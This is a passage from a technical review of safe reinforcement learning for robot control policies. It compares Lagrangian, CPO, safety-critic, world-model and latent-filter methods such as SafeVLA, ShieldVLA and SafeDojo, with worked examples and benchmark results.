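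λ = max{ 0, K_P·e + K_I·Σe + K_D·(rise in J_c since the last batch) }

where e = J_c − d, the algorithm keeps the sum from going below zero, and the three K's are constants that the designer tunes. With K_I = 0.035 and K_P = 0.1, the first batch in the example would set λ to 1.51 instead of 0.39, and training would discourage the shortcut at once. When the cost falls back to the budget, the proportional part disappears immediately, so the price drops much faster. The derivative term raises the price while violations are increasing, even if the robot is still within budget. In simulated navigation tasks, Stooke and colleagues found that these terms reduced both the oscillation and the overspending during training.

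Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) had tried a stricter method in *Constrained Policy Optimization* (CPO), which aims to keep the policy within budget after every update. CPO uses the latest batch to estimate how small changes to the weights would affect reward and cost. It then picks the change that raises reward most while keeping the estimated cost within budget and the action probabilities close to their old values. If no such change exists, it takes a step aimed only at reducing cost. The paper proves a limit on how far one update can exceed the budget, but the limit grows with 1/(1 − γ)², which is 10,000 when γ = 0.99, so the guarantee is weak over long episodes.

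A CPO update also needs information about the curvature of the policy's output, which is awkward to compute for a network with billions of weights. Tayal and Nambi (2026) write in *ShieldVLA* that nobody had published a version of CPO for vision-language-action models (VLAs). Research on large policies has mostly used the Lagrangian method instead.

### SafeVLA's household tasks

In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied the Lagrangian method to a mobile robot with an arm. They built a simulated benchmark called Safety-CHORES from 150,000 computer-generated homes and a library of 800,000 3D objects. Its three tasks are to find an object somewhere in the house, to pick up an object from the surface in front of the robot, and to do both in sequence.

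The cost function covers five kinds of accident. The robot can get stuck or collide repeatedly in a tight corner, hit something it saw earlier but can no longer see, or touch dangerous equipment such as a lit stove. It can also disturb fragile things near its target, or knock down something precarious, such as a knife at the edge of a table, even without touching it directly. A filter built around one ellipsoid could not represent most of these accidents.

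Each violation adds 1 to the cost, so bumping into a sofa counts as much as making a knife fall to the floor. This scoring is crude, but a designer who wants to weight violations differently only has to change the numbers. When an accident unfolds over several steps, the last step receives the whole cost. Zhang and colleagues leave a better way of dividing the cost among the steps to future work.

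They started from SPOC, a policy trained to imitate shortest paths in simulated homes, and fine-tuned it with proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO limits how much each batch can change the probability of an action, here to about 10%. Training took 15 million steps for each of the two simpler tasks and 25 million for the combined task, on eight Nvidia H100 processors. For the object-finding task, they set the budget at 20% of the cost that ordinary reinforcement learning had settled at, which gives the 2.32 used above. A budget of 10% lowered the cost further but slightly reduced task success.

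The strongest earlier method was FLaRe, which fine-tunes a policy by reinforcement learning for task success alone. Zhang and colleagues also tested a version of FLaRe that subtracts a fixed penalty for each violation. The table gives task success rates and average cost per episode.

| Policy | Find: success | Find: cost | Pick up: success | Pick up: cost | Fetch: success | Fetch: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
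| SPOC, imitation only | 43.0% | 13.5 | 86.0% | 10.3 | 14.0% | 14.0 |
| FLaRe, task reward only | 82.2% | 12.4 | 91.2% | 7.1 | 60.5% | 43.4 |
| FLaRe with fixed penalty | 75.0% | 4.8 | 91.8% | 7.5 | 45.0% | 18.2 |
| SafeVLA | 86.5% | 1.9 | 92.8% | 0.4 | 63.7% | 8.1 |

In the published abstract, Zhang and colleagues report 83.58% lower cumulative cost and 3.85% higher task success than FLaRe. The cost reduction is calculated from the totals over the three tasks, 10.3 compared with 62.8 for FLaRe. The increase in task success is relative and amounts to about 3 percentage points.

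The best argument for including safety in the training comes from the fetch task. Training for reward alone, as FLaRe does, raised success from 14% to 60.5% but tripled the violations. SafeVLA, which also trains for safety, succeeded slightly more often than FLaRe with less than a fifth of the violations, so most of FLaRe's violations were not necessary for the task.

A fixed penalty did worse because nobody knows in advance how large it should be. When Zhang and colleagues tried a range of fixed penalties, none that met the cost limit matched the success rate of the adjustable multiplier.

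The training scenes mattered at least as much as the algorithm. When the same method was trained in simplified one-room scenes without the hazardous arrangements, its cost on the finding task was 5.0 instead of 1.9, higher than that of FLaRe with a fixed penalty. Its success rate fell to 64.5%. A policy trained by trial and error learns about the hazards it meets in training, so someone still has to think of them, much as a filter designer has to think of the constraints.

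Zhang and colleagues also gave the policies unfamiliar goals and instructions that made the tasks practically impossible. FLaRe had an average cost of 71.7 and SPOC 14.6, against 2.2 for SafeVLA, which tended to explore cautiously for a while and then stop. They conclude that SafeVLA's safety is largely independent of whether it succeeds, which may be a little strong. In their ordinary tests, the correlation between cost and success was −0.39 for FLaRe and −0.18 for SafeVLA, and the SafeVLA correlation misses significance only because the threshold is strict (p = 0.014 against 0.01).

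### What an average budget allows

SafeVLA still committed about eight violations per fetch episode, which its training objective permits. The multiplier responds only to the average cost, so the penalty for violations can fall even after a batch with one disastrous episode, if the other episodes were mild enough. Zhang and colleagues found that the most extreme episodes no longer occurred in their tests after training, but the update does not require this.

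Hu and colleagues make a related objection, that reinforcement learning treats safety as a soft objective and lets a network's outputs determine the robot's behaviour, with no explicit limit at run time. Setting the cost budget to zero would not fix this, because the network only approximates the best policy and training only estimates the policy's cost.

Training can discourage an action that leads to a collision 20 steps later, because the cost advantage A_c includes violations from the rest of the episode. Another common complaint, that penalties respond to accidents after they happen, is therefore less true of the policy than of the multiplier, which rises only after a batch with too many violations.

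This estimate cannot identify when a collision has become unavoidable. One certain crash and a 10% chance of ten light bumps both have an expected cost of 1.0, but the robot may still be able to avoid contact in the second case, whereas in the first it should already have acted differently. Hamilton-Jacobi (HJ) reachability distinguishes these cases because its value depends on the worst moment ahead instead of on a total.

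### Learning the point of no return

ShieldVLA trains a network to estimate the HJ value from experience. This network is a safety critic. It takes an image o and a proposed action a, and estimates the smallest safety margin the robot will have from then on if it acts as safely as it can. Tayal and Nambi use a form of the HJ equation that Fisac and co-authors developed for reinforcement learning in 2019:

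Q(o, a) ← (1 − γ)·ℓ(o) + γ·min{ ℓ(o), Q(o′, a′) }

The margin ℓ(o) is positive in a safe state and negative during a violation, o′ is the next image, and a′ is the next action. The classical method needs a model to compute what comes next, but here no model is necessary because the next image comes from a recording.

Suppose a collision with a margin of −0.3 has become unavoidable, and the margin is still 0.5 at every step before the collision. With γ = 0.99, the value one step earlier is 0.005 + 0.99 × (−0.3) = −0.292. Two steps earlier it is −0.284. The negative value spreads backwards through the recordings to states where nothing looks wrong yet, and it stops where another action would have avoided the collision.

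The discount limits how many steps before a collision the critic can detect it. In this example the limit is 47 steps. If an unavoidable collision were further away than that, the value would be positive and the critic would classify the state as safe. With γ = 0.95, which Tayal and Nambi use for a small wheeled robot, the limit is 10 steps, or one second. This is probably enough for a robot with a top speed of 1 m/s, but it would not be for a loaded truck. The equation also averages over what might happen next, whereas the filters in the last section are designed for the worst disturbance.

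Each recorded step contributes to one of two updates, depending on the critic's value for the policy's action. If the value is above a small threshold, the step is used only to improve the task reward. If it is below the threshold, the update ignores the reward and moves the action in the direction that raises the critic's value most. A multiplier still adjusts the strength of this recovery update, but it does not affect steps above the threshold. What happens near a vase therefore should not make the robot more cautious in an empty room. After training, the policy runs without the critic.

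The margin ℓ has to come from images too. For the wheeled robot, a vision-language model scores each frame on five questions: how close the nearest obstacle is, whether the robot is heading towards it, whether the two are touching, how much of the obstacle is hidden, and how much room there is to manoeuvre. A weighted sum of these scores gives a danger score. The only other label is whether anything unsafe happened in the episode. A logistic regression uses that label to set the danger score at which the margin changes sign, so nobody has to label individual frames.

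### ShieldVLA on five benchmarks

Tayal and Nambi compared ShieldVLA with SafeVLA on five simulated benchmarks. In the first, a simple car moves at constant speed and can only steer. In the second, a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, has to reach a ball of a given colour with an obstacle in the way. Two more come from Safety-CHORES. In the last, a Franka arm has to reach a target on a table without touching an upright cylinder. They also tested VisionCBF, a run-time filter that applies a control barrier function to camera images. They measured the safe success rate, which counts a run as a success only if the robot reaches the goal without any violation.

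| Benchmark | Filter: safe success | Filter: cost | SafeVLA: safe success | SafeVLA: cost | ShieldVLA: safe success | ShieldVLA: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering-only car | 18% | 1.3 | 22% | 2.7 | 32% | 1.3 |
| TurtleBot | 38% | 12.1 | 34% | 14.6 | 54% | 6.9 |
| Household navigation | 24% | 1.2 | 59% | 1.8 | 68% | 1.4 |
| Household fetching | 18% | 6.3 | 34% | 9.0 | 49% | 5.5 |
| Franka arm | 29% | 6.8 | 34% | 13.4 | 45% | 3.5 |

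ShieldVLA's headline result is 57% lower cost than SafeVLA and a safe success rate 0.13 higher. The success rate figure matches the table, but the cost figure seems a little high, since the reductions in the table average 47% across the benchmarks and the total cost falls by 55%. The improvement is still large and consistent, and it varied little over three training runs of ShieldVLA, though SafeVLA's figures have no such check.

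The filter's results support the claim that a trained policy can plan around danger. On household navigation, the filter had a slightly lower safety cost than ShieldVLA, but it reached the goal safely in only 24% of episodes, compared with 45% for the same kind of policy with no protection. This is only one filter, and a better one might interfere less with the task.

In a TurtleBot experiment, Tayal and Nambi separated the effect of the critic from that of the two-part update by keeping the critic but using its value as an ordinary Lagrangian penalty. This version had a cost of 7.8 and a safe success rate of 33%. Compared with SafeVLA, the new critic and its image-based scores cut the cost by almost half but did not improve success. Splitting the update lowered the cost only a little further, to 6.9, but raised safe success to 54%. So the critic seems to account for most of the gain in safety,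 and the split update for the robot's ability to complete its tasks.

### Anticipating harm without a model

These results contradict the broad claim that model-free methods cannot anticipate harm. The critic estimates whether failure is coming without predicting the next image. Its ability to anticipate failure also does not depend on the vision-language model, which judged danger poorly. On the TurtleBot, that model scored an unsafe frame worse than a safe one only 61% of the time before contact, where chance is 50%. On the household tasks the figure was 55%, and the prompt there states that the simulator has already detected a violation.

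Tayal and Nambi offer more convincing evidence from a test in which they replaced those scores with a signal that changes only on collision. The resulting policies had a lower cost than SafeVLA on all four benchmarks where they tried this. Cost fell to 2.8 on the TurtleBot and 1.2 on the Franka arm. The policies became too cautious, with safe success rates of 31% and 25%, because the critic switched them to recovery too early. The critic had learned to act well before a collision, even though its training signal changed only when one occurred.

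ShieldVLA still had to learn from collisions. *SafeDojo* makes two narrower criticisms of model-free methods, that they need too many trials and that they explore unsafely while they learn, and both apply to ShieldVLA. It used the same 15 and 25 million steps on the household tasks as SafeVLA, and its critic can learn where the boundary of the safe set lies only if the robot keeps going near it. In a simulator this takes computing time, but a physical robot would break objects such as vases while it learned.

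Tayal and Nambi describe all their safety results as empirical, because the mathematical guarantee for the HJ equation does not carry over to a neural network trained on limited data. They have not yet tried the method on a physical robot. They also warn that when unsafe events are very rare, the critic gets too few examples and the designer has to set its threshold by hand. For example, a robot trained only in homes without candles would get no warning from such a critic about the first candle it encounters.

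## The case for learning safety inside a learned model

With a world model, most of the close calls that ShieldVLA's safety critic has to learn from can be predicted instead of happening to the real robot. Suppose the wheeled robot brakes a few times from different speeds in the middle of an empty hall. From those recordings, an algorithm can estimate that full braking slows the robot by 2 m/s every second. If the designer also specifies that a distance below zero is a crash, the model can predict that the robot would crash if it drove at a wall at 2 m/s and started braking only 0.9 m away. The policy can learn from this prediction to brake earlier, without the real robot ever having been near a wall.

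A world model can also keep learning from old recordings, because a recording of how the brakes responded remains correct however the policy changes. PPO, the algorithm behind SafeVLA, learns from what the current policy has just done, so it has to discard each batch soon after the policy changes. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (As, Usmanova and colleagues, 2022) trained simulated robots on about 12 million predicted steps for every 1,000-step episode they ran.

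For large policies, the best evidence of this saving comes from *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). They used LIBERO, the robot-arm benchmark that SafeLIBERO extends with obstacles, and gave each method the same 2,500 trajectories per group of tasks. The initial policy, a VLA that had seen one demonstration of each task, succeeded in 40.5% of trials. Reinforcement learning directly on the trajectories raised this to 44.6%, while training a world model on them and letting the policy practise inside it raised it to 69.5%. They did not count collisions, so the results support the claim about data but don't show that the method is safer.

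The advantage of a learned model may shrink when data are plentiful. Shmueli and Shperberg (2026), in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, tested teams of units in the game StarCraft, with a constraint on lost units. A model-free method typically needed more than ten times as much experience to match their model-based one, but with 50 times as much it did better in 18 of 24 settings. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) claims only that a world model can reveal danger earlier, and adds that such a model does not replace a safety layer.

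### How the loop works

The robot first acts and records each observation, action, reward and cost. An algorithm then fits the world model to the recordings and uses the model to improve the robot's policy. The robot repeats these steps because a better policy takes it to places that the first recordings do not cover.

Many of these models use a design called the recurrent state-space model. An encoder compresses each camera image into a short list of numbers. A recurrent network combines this list with a running summary of the past and the robot's action to predict the next list. Training reduces the difference between the prediction and the encoder's output for the real next image. After training, the model can run for many steps without images by using its last prediction as input. Researchers call these sequences of predictions imagined trajectories or rollouts.

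Small additional networks estimate reward and cost from the compressed state. Shmueli and Shperberg point out that without a cost network, nothing in training makes the compressed state keep the information that cost depends on. A vase may cover only a few pixels, so a model trained only to reproduce images could leave it out with little increase in error.

The predicted cost of a trajectory of H steps is then

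Ĵ_c = ĉ₀ + γĉ₁ + … + γᴴ⁻¹ĉ_{H−1} + γᴴV_c(ŝ_H)

where ĉ is the predicted cost at each step and ŝ_H is the last predicted state. V_c is a cost critic, which estimates all the cost still to come after that state. Suppose the wheeled robot plans to coast at 2 m/s for five steps of 0.1 seconds, starting 1.5 m from the wall. All five predicted costs are zero, but the plan ends 0.5 m from the wall, where the robot can no longer stop. A good critic adds the coming crash to the total.

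The algorithm can use these predictions to search for a good action sequence at every control step, which is called planning. Alternatively, it can use them to train a policy that later runs without the model.

### From positions and speeds to camera images

Early safe methods of this kind mostly described the state as a short list of positions and speeds. In 2020, Liu and co-authors trained several neural networks to predict such states and used them for planning, rejecting any action sequence whose predicted cost was too high. Their planner had no critic, so it did not account for anything beyond its last predicted step.

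LAMBDA, a method by As and colleagues, trains a policy on imagined trajectories, using a Lagrange multiplier for the cost. They tested it on six simulated tasks in which a robot has to reach a goal, press a button or push a box without hitting anything else. It learned from 64 × 64-pixel images taken from the robot's viewpoint. LAMBDA was the only method in their tests to end up within the budget of 25 units of cost per 1,000-step episode on all six tasks. When they kept its world model but replaced the policy with Liu and co-authors' planner, the results were considerably worse, which they attributed to the missing critic.

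LAMBDA never learned to push the box to its goal, apparently because the robot could see too little of the scene. It also met the budget only at the end of training. Yarden As and colleagues suggest that a method given the rule for what counts as unsafe, as the wheeled robot in the empty hall was, might learn without any real violations.

In *SafeDreamer*, Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023) aimed for near-zero safety costs. Of the seven earlier safe methods they list, only LAMBDA and one other could learn from images. One version of SafeDreamer plans at every control step. It draws many action sequences at random, adds some from a policy trained only for reward, and predicts the reward and cost of each. If too few sequences stay within the cost limit, it keeps those with the lowest cost. Otherwise, it keeps the highest-reward sequences among those within the limit. It then draws new sequences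 around the ones it kept, repeats this several times, and sends the robot the first action of a final sequence.

Another version trains a policy on imagined trajectories of 15 steps, which avoids the delay of planning. On five image-based tasks, it earned about as much reward as LAMBDA, and its penalty for unsafe behavior was 94.3% lower.

Planning earned more reward where obstacles moved, perhaps because the planner could update its predictions at every step. The trained policy was better at pushing a box. It learned to wedge the robot's head into a gap in the box and push quickly, which the planners had difficulty learning to do. Both versions depended heavily on the model, and the achievable cost changed a great deal when Huang and colleagues changed the model's size or how it learned to reproduce images.

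### How SafeDojo trains a large policy

SafeDreamer learned a new world model for every task. *SafeDojo* (June 2026) starts from Wan 2.2, a large model already trained to generate video, and fine-tunes it to take robot actions as an input. The fine-tuning recordings come from a simulator, and half of them contain collisions. For a physical arm, training adds 50 collision-free demonstrations per task, so the system learns about collisions entirely from simulation.

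The VLA proposes eight control steps at a time, and for each set the video model predicts eight frames, along with its compressed internal state. The VLA then proposes the next eight steps from the last predicted frame. A 240-step attempt takes 30 such rounds.

A success classifier estimates the probability that the task is complete in each predicted frame, and the average over all frames is the trajectory's reward r. The safety head, the network that estimates the probability of contact, uses the proposed actions and the model's state before the eight steps, but not the frames predicted for those steps. When the evaluation also used the predicted states, safe success on one task rose from 48% to 50%, but task success fell from 60% to 58% and the robot took longer. Foresight within each run of eight steps therefore seems to come mainly from the safety head, while the video model predicts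 the situations that follow.

The trajectory's cost c is the mean of its 16 highest contact probabilities. Suppose the gripper brushes a carton for four steps out of 240, and the contact probability is 0.9 at those steps and 0.05 at the rest. The mean over all steps would be 0.06, which hides the contact, but the mean of the highest 16 is 0.26. However, contact that lasts 16 steps has the same cost as contact that lasts 200.

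For each starting image and instruction, the policy makes 16 attempts in the model. The algorithm is a version of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each attempt with the others in its group instead of training a critic. The combined advantage of attempt i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄)/σ_r − λ(cᵢ − c̄)/σ_c

where r̄ and c̄ are the group's mean reward and cost, and σ_r and σ_c are their standard deviations. Dividing reward and cost by their own spreads stops whichever varies more from drowning out the other. However, it also means that when all 16 attempts are almost equally safe, tiny differences in cost count as much as large ones would in another group.

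After each group, the algorithm adjusts the multiplier:

λ ← max{ 0, λ + 0.05(c̄ − 0.2) }

The cost budget is 0.2, and λ, the weight on cost, also starts at 0.2. If an attempt's reward is one standard deviation above the mean and its cost is two above, its combined advantage is 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.6, so training encourages it until λ reaches 0.5. If the mean cost stayed at 0.4, each update would raise λ by 0.01, and λ would take 30 updates to reach 0.5, in a training run of only 20 to 100 updates.

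SafeDojo's results depend heavily on the starting value of its multiplier, λ. On one task, safe success was 38% when λ started at 0.1, 58% at 0.2 and 26% at 0.6. In a separate test on that task with a start of 0.3, holding λ fixed lowered safe success only from 48% to 46% and raised task success from 60% to 68%. In practice, the multiplier seems to behave much like a fixed penalty that somebody has to tune. Removing the safety head had a larger effect, lowering safe success to 38%.

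### When the policy learns the model's mistakes

A policy that trains in a world model learns whatever raises its predicted score, including actions that score well only because the model is wrong. Jiang and colleagues show a grasp that succeeds in the predicted video but fails on the robot. If training rewards such grasps, the policy will attempt more of them. The model can also get costs wrong. If it wrongly predicts that the gripper will clear the edge of a carton, it assigns a low cost to a shortcut that causes a collision.

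Jiang and colleagues give two reasons why the errors grow. The model takes its own frames as input, so a small early mistake affects every later frame. The policy also changes during training, and its actions differ increasingly from those in the recordings. *WoVR+* (2026) adds that overly random exploration can make the errors worse. This limits the benefit of letting a robot try actions safely in imagination, because the predictions are least reliable for the actions that differ most from the recorded ones.

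Small prediction errors can quickly use up a safety margin. Suppose the wheeled robot is 2 m from the wall, moving at 2 m/s, and plans to coast for five steps of 0.1 seconds and then brake fully for ten. It will actually travel 1 m while coasting and 1 m while braking, so it will stop with its bumper against the wall. If the model underestimates the movement by 1 cm at every step, it will predict that the robot stops 15 cm from the wall. If each step also enlarged the existing error by 10%, the error would reach 15 cm within ten steps instead of fifteen.

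Shmueli and Shperberg derive an exact expression for the difference between the real and the imagined cost of a policy over H steps:

J_c − Ĵ_c = Σₜ γᵗ( B_c(t) + γB_V(t) ),  for t from 0 to H − 1

B_c(t) is the average error in the predicted cost at step t. B_V(t) is the average effect of errors in the predicted next state on the predicted cost of the remaining steps. Both are averages over the states the real system visits, and errors in opposite directions cancel.

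From this they calculate how far below the budget the imagined cost must be for the real cost to stay within it. For 14 steps and γ = 0.99, that margin is 13.1ε_c + 83.2c_maxε_P, where ε_c bounds the error in predicted cost, ε_P bounds the error in the probabilities of the next state, and c_max is the largest possible cost of one step. Errors in the next-state probabilities add much more to the margin because they affect every later step. Once ε_P exceeds 0.16, the margin is larger than any possible gap between imagined and real cost, and they found no useful way to bound ε_P from recorded data.

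In experiments on StarCraft teams and simulated walking robots, the model under-predicted the safety cost in 17 of 18 runs, by about a third in the two cases with reported figures. At that rate, a policy that exactly meets its cost limit in the model would exceed it by about half in reality. The figure for a VLA would probably differ, but SafeDojo sets its multiplier from predicted costs, so any under-prediction would make it too lenient as well.

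Shmueli and Shperberg avoid part of this problem by using the cost of real episodes to set the multiplier. The policy still learns from imagined costs, but the penalty rises as long as real costs exceed the budget. In one StarCraft battle, this reduced the average cost from 2.49 to 2.05 without lowering the win rate, but the difference could be chance because there were only three runs, with a spread of about 0.4. Using this method on a robot arm would require running the partly trained policy and counting real collisions, which SafeDojo is designed to avoid.

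### Shorter predictions and newer data

Predicting fewer steps gives errors less time to build up. In the formula for the margin, cutting the horizon from 14 steps to 7 reduces the weight on next-state errors from 83 to 20. SafeDreamer follows this approach by predicting 15-step trajectories and using a cost critic to estimate the costs after that. The critic also has errors, but they do not grow with each predicted step.

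A short prediction is only useful if it includes the dangerous moment. Jiang and colleagues therefore start some imagined trajectories close to states where the current policy has failed, such as just before a difficult grasp, so the model doesn't have to predict the whole approach first. According to *PRIME W0* (2026), the VLA-MBPO method also limits compounding errors by branching off short predictions a few actions at a time.

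SafeDojo is more exposed to this problem because it predicts whole attempts. It occasionally freezes the input frames during training to try to make the video model more tolerant of imperfect input. Jiang and colleagues add noise to the input frames for the same reason. They also always include the first real frame of the attempt, which helps keep the background and layout from drifting.

Researchers can update the world model as the policy changes. Jiang and colleagues used 1,500 of their 2,500 trajectories to train the first world model, trained the policy in it, and then collected the other 1,000 with the improved policy to refine the model. In *HaWMPO*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) later reran the method with a world model trained only once. The method averaged 60.9% task success on three groups of tasks, compared with 80.8% in the original results. Other settings also differed, so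 the missing update may explain only part of the gap.

*PRIME W0* describes another method, World-VLA-Loop, that uses the policy's failures to correct the model. This is a sensible way to find the model's errors, but when the failures are collisions, they have to happen in a simulator or on a real robot before the method can use them.

### Pessimistic costs

LAMBDA accounts for the uncertainty by sampling several versions of the world model that fit the recordings about equally well and predicting the policy's cost in each. It then trains on the highest cost. The wheeled robot with worn brakes would therefore learn to stop in time even with the weakest brakes that fit the recordings, much like the filter that allowed for a range of braking powers. As more recordings come in, the estimates should converge and the policy can brake later.

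LAMBDA also uses the highest estimate for reward, which encourages the robot to try things that might work. This combination produced policies that were safer and better at their tasks than averaging over the sampled models did.

The approach assumes that the plausible models include the true one. If no recording shows a glass breaking, every sampled model may predict that the glass will not break, and taking the worst of them will not help. The same limitation applies to ensembles, groups of separately trained models, which Schoellig and colleagues list as another way to estimate uncertainty. Keeping several copies of a large video model would also take a lot of memory and computation, and SafeDojo uses only one.

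A cheaper option is to train a second network to recognise bad predictions. Chen and colleagues generated videos from recorded actions and compared them with what really happened, using measures of appearance, depth, motion and image quality. They then trained a network to estimate the resulting unreliability score H, between 0 and 1, when no real video is available. The reward for a predicted run of actions becomes

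R̂ = (1 − αH)R

With α = 0.3 and H = 0.8, an apparent success earns 0.76 of its usual reward. Reducing rewards this way raised average task success to 63.7%, against 60.9% for the paper's rerun of WoVR. In 40 trials each on a physical robot, the paper's policy succeeded 32 times and WoVR's 29 times, too few trials to establish a difference. The best α varied between groups of tasks. Two groups did best at 0.3, because a stronger penalty also discards useful practice, but a third did best at 1.

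The method has no safety cost. Adapting it for safety would require reversing the correction so that it raises the predicted cost of unreliable runs. Otherwise, multiplying that cost by the same factor would make the least certain actions look safest.

### SafeDojo's checks on its own predictions

*SafeDojo* tests the safety head on held-out recordings, with inputs generated by the video model as in real use. ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen step with contact gets a higher score than a randomly chosen step without, ranged from 97% on the tasks that vary an object's position to 91% on the long tasks, where errors have the most time to accumulate. The success classifier classified 97% to nearly 100% of frames correctly.

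These good results make it plausible that the policy learns from real differences in risk. But ROC-AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If the head halved every contact probability, its ROC-AUC would stay the same while the predicted cost fell by half, and a policy well over budget could appear to be within budget. The recordings also cannot include every action the policy will discover later, and training will favour actions whose risk the head underestimates.

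The budget is lenient. If contact were certain for at least 16 steps in 3 of the 16 attempts and the others had none, the mean cost would be 3/16, or about 0.19. That is under the budget, so the multiplier would fall.

For one task, the paper reports a mean predicted cost of 0.101 for the final policy, about half the budget, but cautions that this does not establish that the policy satisfies the original constraint in deployment. The caution is justified, because the policy hit the obstacle in 28% of test trials in the simulator for the same task. Either a lenient budget or a model that under-predicts contact could explain the collisions, and the published figures are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

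## The case for combining filters with learning

A safety filter could prevent some of the collisions that remain after training in a world model, but most of the filters described so far need someone to specify the failure set and the robot's dynamics. Some researchers therefore combine the three methods in one system and use learning to build the filter.

Hsu and colleagues, from Jaime Fisac's group at Princeton, expect the next generation of robots to need both hand-written models and learned methods, because hand-written models are hard to extend to complicated robots and surroundings, and learned methods lack well-understood guarantees. In their framework, an engineer can replace a filter's fallback policy, its monitor or its rule for intervening with a learned version. Andrea Bajcsy's group at Carnegie Mellon has applied the idea to hazards such as spilled food, which a person can recognise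 in a picture but cannot describe with an equation.

### How a latent safety filter works

*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a filter meant to keep a Franka robot arm from spilling Skittles when it picks up an open bag of them. Writing a constraint for this would be extremely difficult because the sweets slide around inside a soft bag, where the cameras can't see them.

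They first recorded 1,300 trajectories. The arm moved at random in 1,000 of them, picked up the bag without a spill in 150, and spilled sweets in the other 150. They used these recordings to train a world model with a compressed internal state, the latent state z.

The lead author then marked the frame in each trajectory where a spill began, which took about 2.5 hours in total. A small network trained on these labels computes a margin ℓ(z) that is positive for safe states and negative once sweets have fallen out.

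This margin detects a spill only after it has happened. To find the point of no return, they ran the Hamilton-Jacobi (HJ) calculation inside the world model:

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), maxₐ E[ V(z′) ] }

Here z′ is the predicted next latent state, and E is the average over the model's predictions. The latent state contains nearly 100,000 numbers, too many for a grid, so a neural network approximates V. A second network, the fallback policy, learns to choose the actions that lead to the highest V. Both networks train on trajectories that the model generates starting from recorded images, so training them causes no more spills.

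At run time, the filter checks actions 15 times a second. It encodes the latest images, predicts one step ahead with the proposed action, and computes V for the result. If V is above 0.3, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise, the fallback policy takes over. In theory the threshold could be zero, but a higher one allows for errors and delays. Each check starts from new images, so prediction errors can't build up while the robot runs, as they can over a whole imagined attempt in SafeDojo. They can still distort V, which the network learned from longer imagined trajectories.

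### Spilled sweets and falling blocks

The same filter worked with several controllers. When a person operating the arm remotely grabbed the bag by its closed end and pulled up sharply, the filter overrode the movement. It also slowed the person's side-to-side swings enough to keep the sweets in the bag, and did not interfere when they held the bag by its open end.

Nakamura and colleagues also deliberately trained a bad policy, using demonstrations in which the arm lifted a sealed bag by the wrong end. With an open bag, this policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 with it. In 3 of those 4 runs only one sweet fell out, and in the other the bag lost 24% of its contents, whereas the unfiltered policy often spilled about 85%. A well-trained policy spilled one sweet in 15 runs both with and without the filter, so the filter did not seem to hinder it.

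The toppling experiment was done only in simulation. An arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones, and could touch and tilt the red blocks but not knock them over, so a filter that forbids contact would be too strict. Over 50 runs, the latent filter reduced the share of runs with a fallen red block from 36% to 20% and raised safe successes from 64% to 80%. In one recorded failure, V was already negative at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip, but the margin turned negative only at step 28, when they had fallen.

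For comparison, Nakamura and colleagues trained a different safety critic that estimates the probability of a violation. With a threshold of 0.1, it let blocks fall in 28% of runs. A threshold of 0.05 reduced this to 22% but left the task unfinished in 70% of runs. They conclude that their filter is less sensitive to tuning, but they report its results at only one threshold, so the comparison doesn't show that.

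The Skittles filter failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M bags, which are stiffer than the bags in its training data. The filter has no formal assurance of safety, because its world model, margin and V may all contain errors.

### Filters learned without a world model

The HJ calculation also works without a world model. ShieldVLA's safety critic learned the value of an action from recorded steps, and Tayal and Nambi discarded the critic after training. A designer could keep it as a filter that accepts an action with a positive value and otherwise switches to the action with the highest value. Nakamura and colleagues trained such a filter as a benchmark, using a simulated car that moves at constant speed and can only steer. The filter received the car's exact position and heading. They tested it from 250 starting states in which an exact solution could avoid the obstacle, and it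 kept the car safe from 246 of them. Their latent filter, which used images, kept the car safe from 240. A learned value can therefore come close to the exact one on a small problem, but nobody can verify it by inspecting the network.

Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, tried to make the learned filter easier to check. They started from a predictive filter for robots with linear dynamics, where the next state is Ax + Bu for state x and action u. Such a filter solves

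minimise ‖u₀ − û‖²  subject to  Hy + Wx + b ≥ 0

where û is the proposed action, y is a planned sequence of actions, and u₀ is the first action in that sequence. Engineers normally calculate H, W and b from A, B and the safety limits. Yin and colleagues learned them by trial and error with PPO, the algorithm behind SafeVLA. The reward penalises violations and changes to the proposed action, and adds a bonus when the filter leaves the action almost unchanged. Each time step also earns a small reward, because otherwise the filter might learn to end an episode early to avoid further penalties.

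The learned quadratic program was tested as a safety filter on three small simulated systems. In one, a cart had to balance a pole while noise was added to the controller's commands. At the second-highest noise level, the cart broke a safety limit in 79% of time steps without a filter and in 7% with a filter made from an ordinary neural network. The learned program and a conventional predictive filter had no violations. At the highest level, the conventional filter found no solution, the neural network had violations in 10% of steps, and the learned program still had none. The learned program needed about 60,000 arithmetic operations per step, compared with 2.2 million for the conventional filter.

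These are good results, though 100 episodes without a violation rule out only failure rates above about 3% per episode. The conventional filter may also have been a weak baseline. It found no solution even on a system whose linear model was exact, which should not happen if its plans always end in a suitable safe region. It also changed the commands less than the learned filter did when there was little noise.

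An engineer can analyse the learned quadratic program after training because of its structure. Yin and colleagues set up a search over every state in a chosen safe set and every action a policy might propose, to find the next state that is furthest outside the set. If even that state is inside, the filter keeps the robot in the set forever. The exact search is hard, so they suggest an easier calculation that can prove the filter safe but may be inconclusive.

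This certificate needs A and B, so verification requires the model that training avoided. It also assumes the solver runs until it has the exact answer, whereas the filter stops after a small number of steps, such as ten, to save computation. The paper reports no completed certificate for any of its systems. Those systems have states of at most four numbers, so the method has not yet been tried on anything like a bag of sweets.

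### What the camera does not show

A filter that works from images can also fail because its camera doesn't show the hazard, and better training may not solve this. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, had a Franka arm hold a pan of wax on a hotplate. The filter had to lift the pan before the wax passed 72 °C. With an infrared camera it did so in all 20 trials, but with only an ordinary colour camera it left the pan on the hotplate in 17 of 20.

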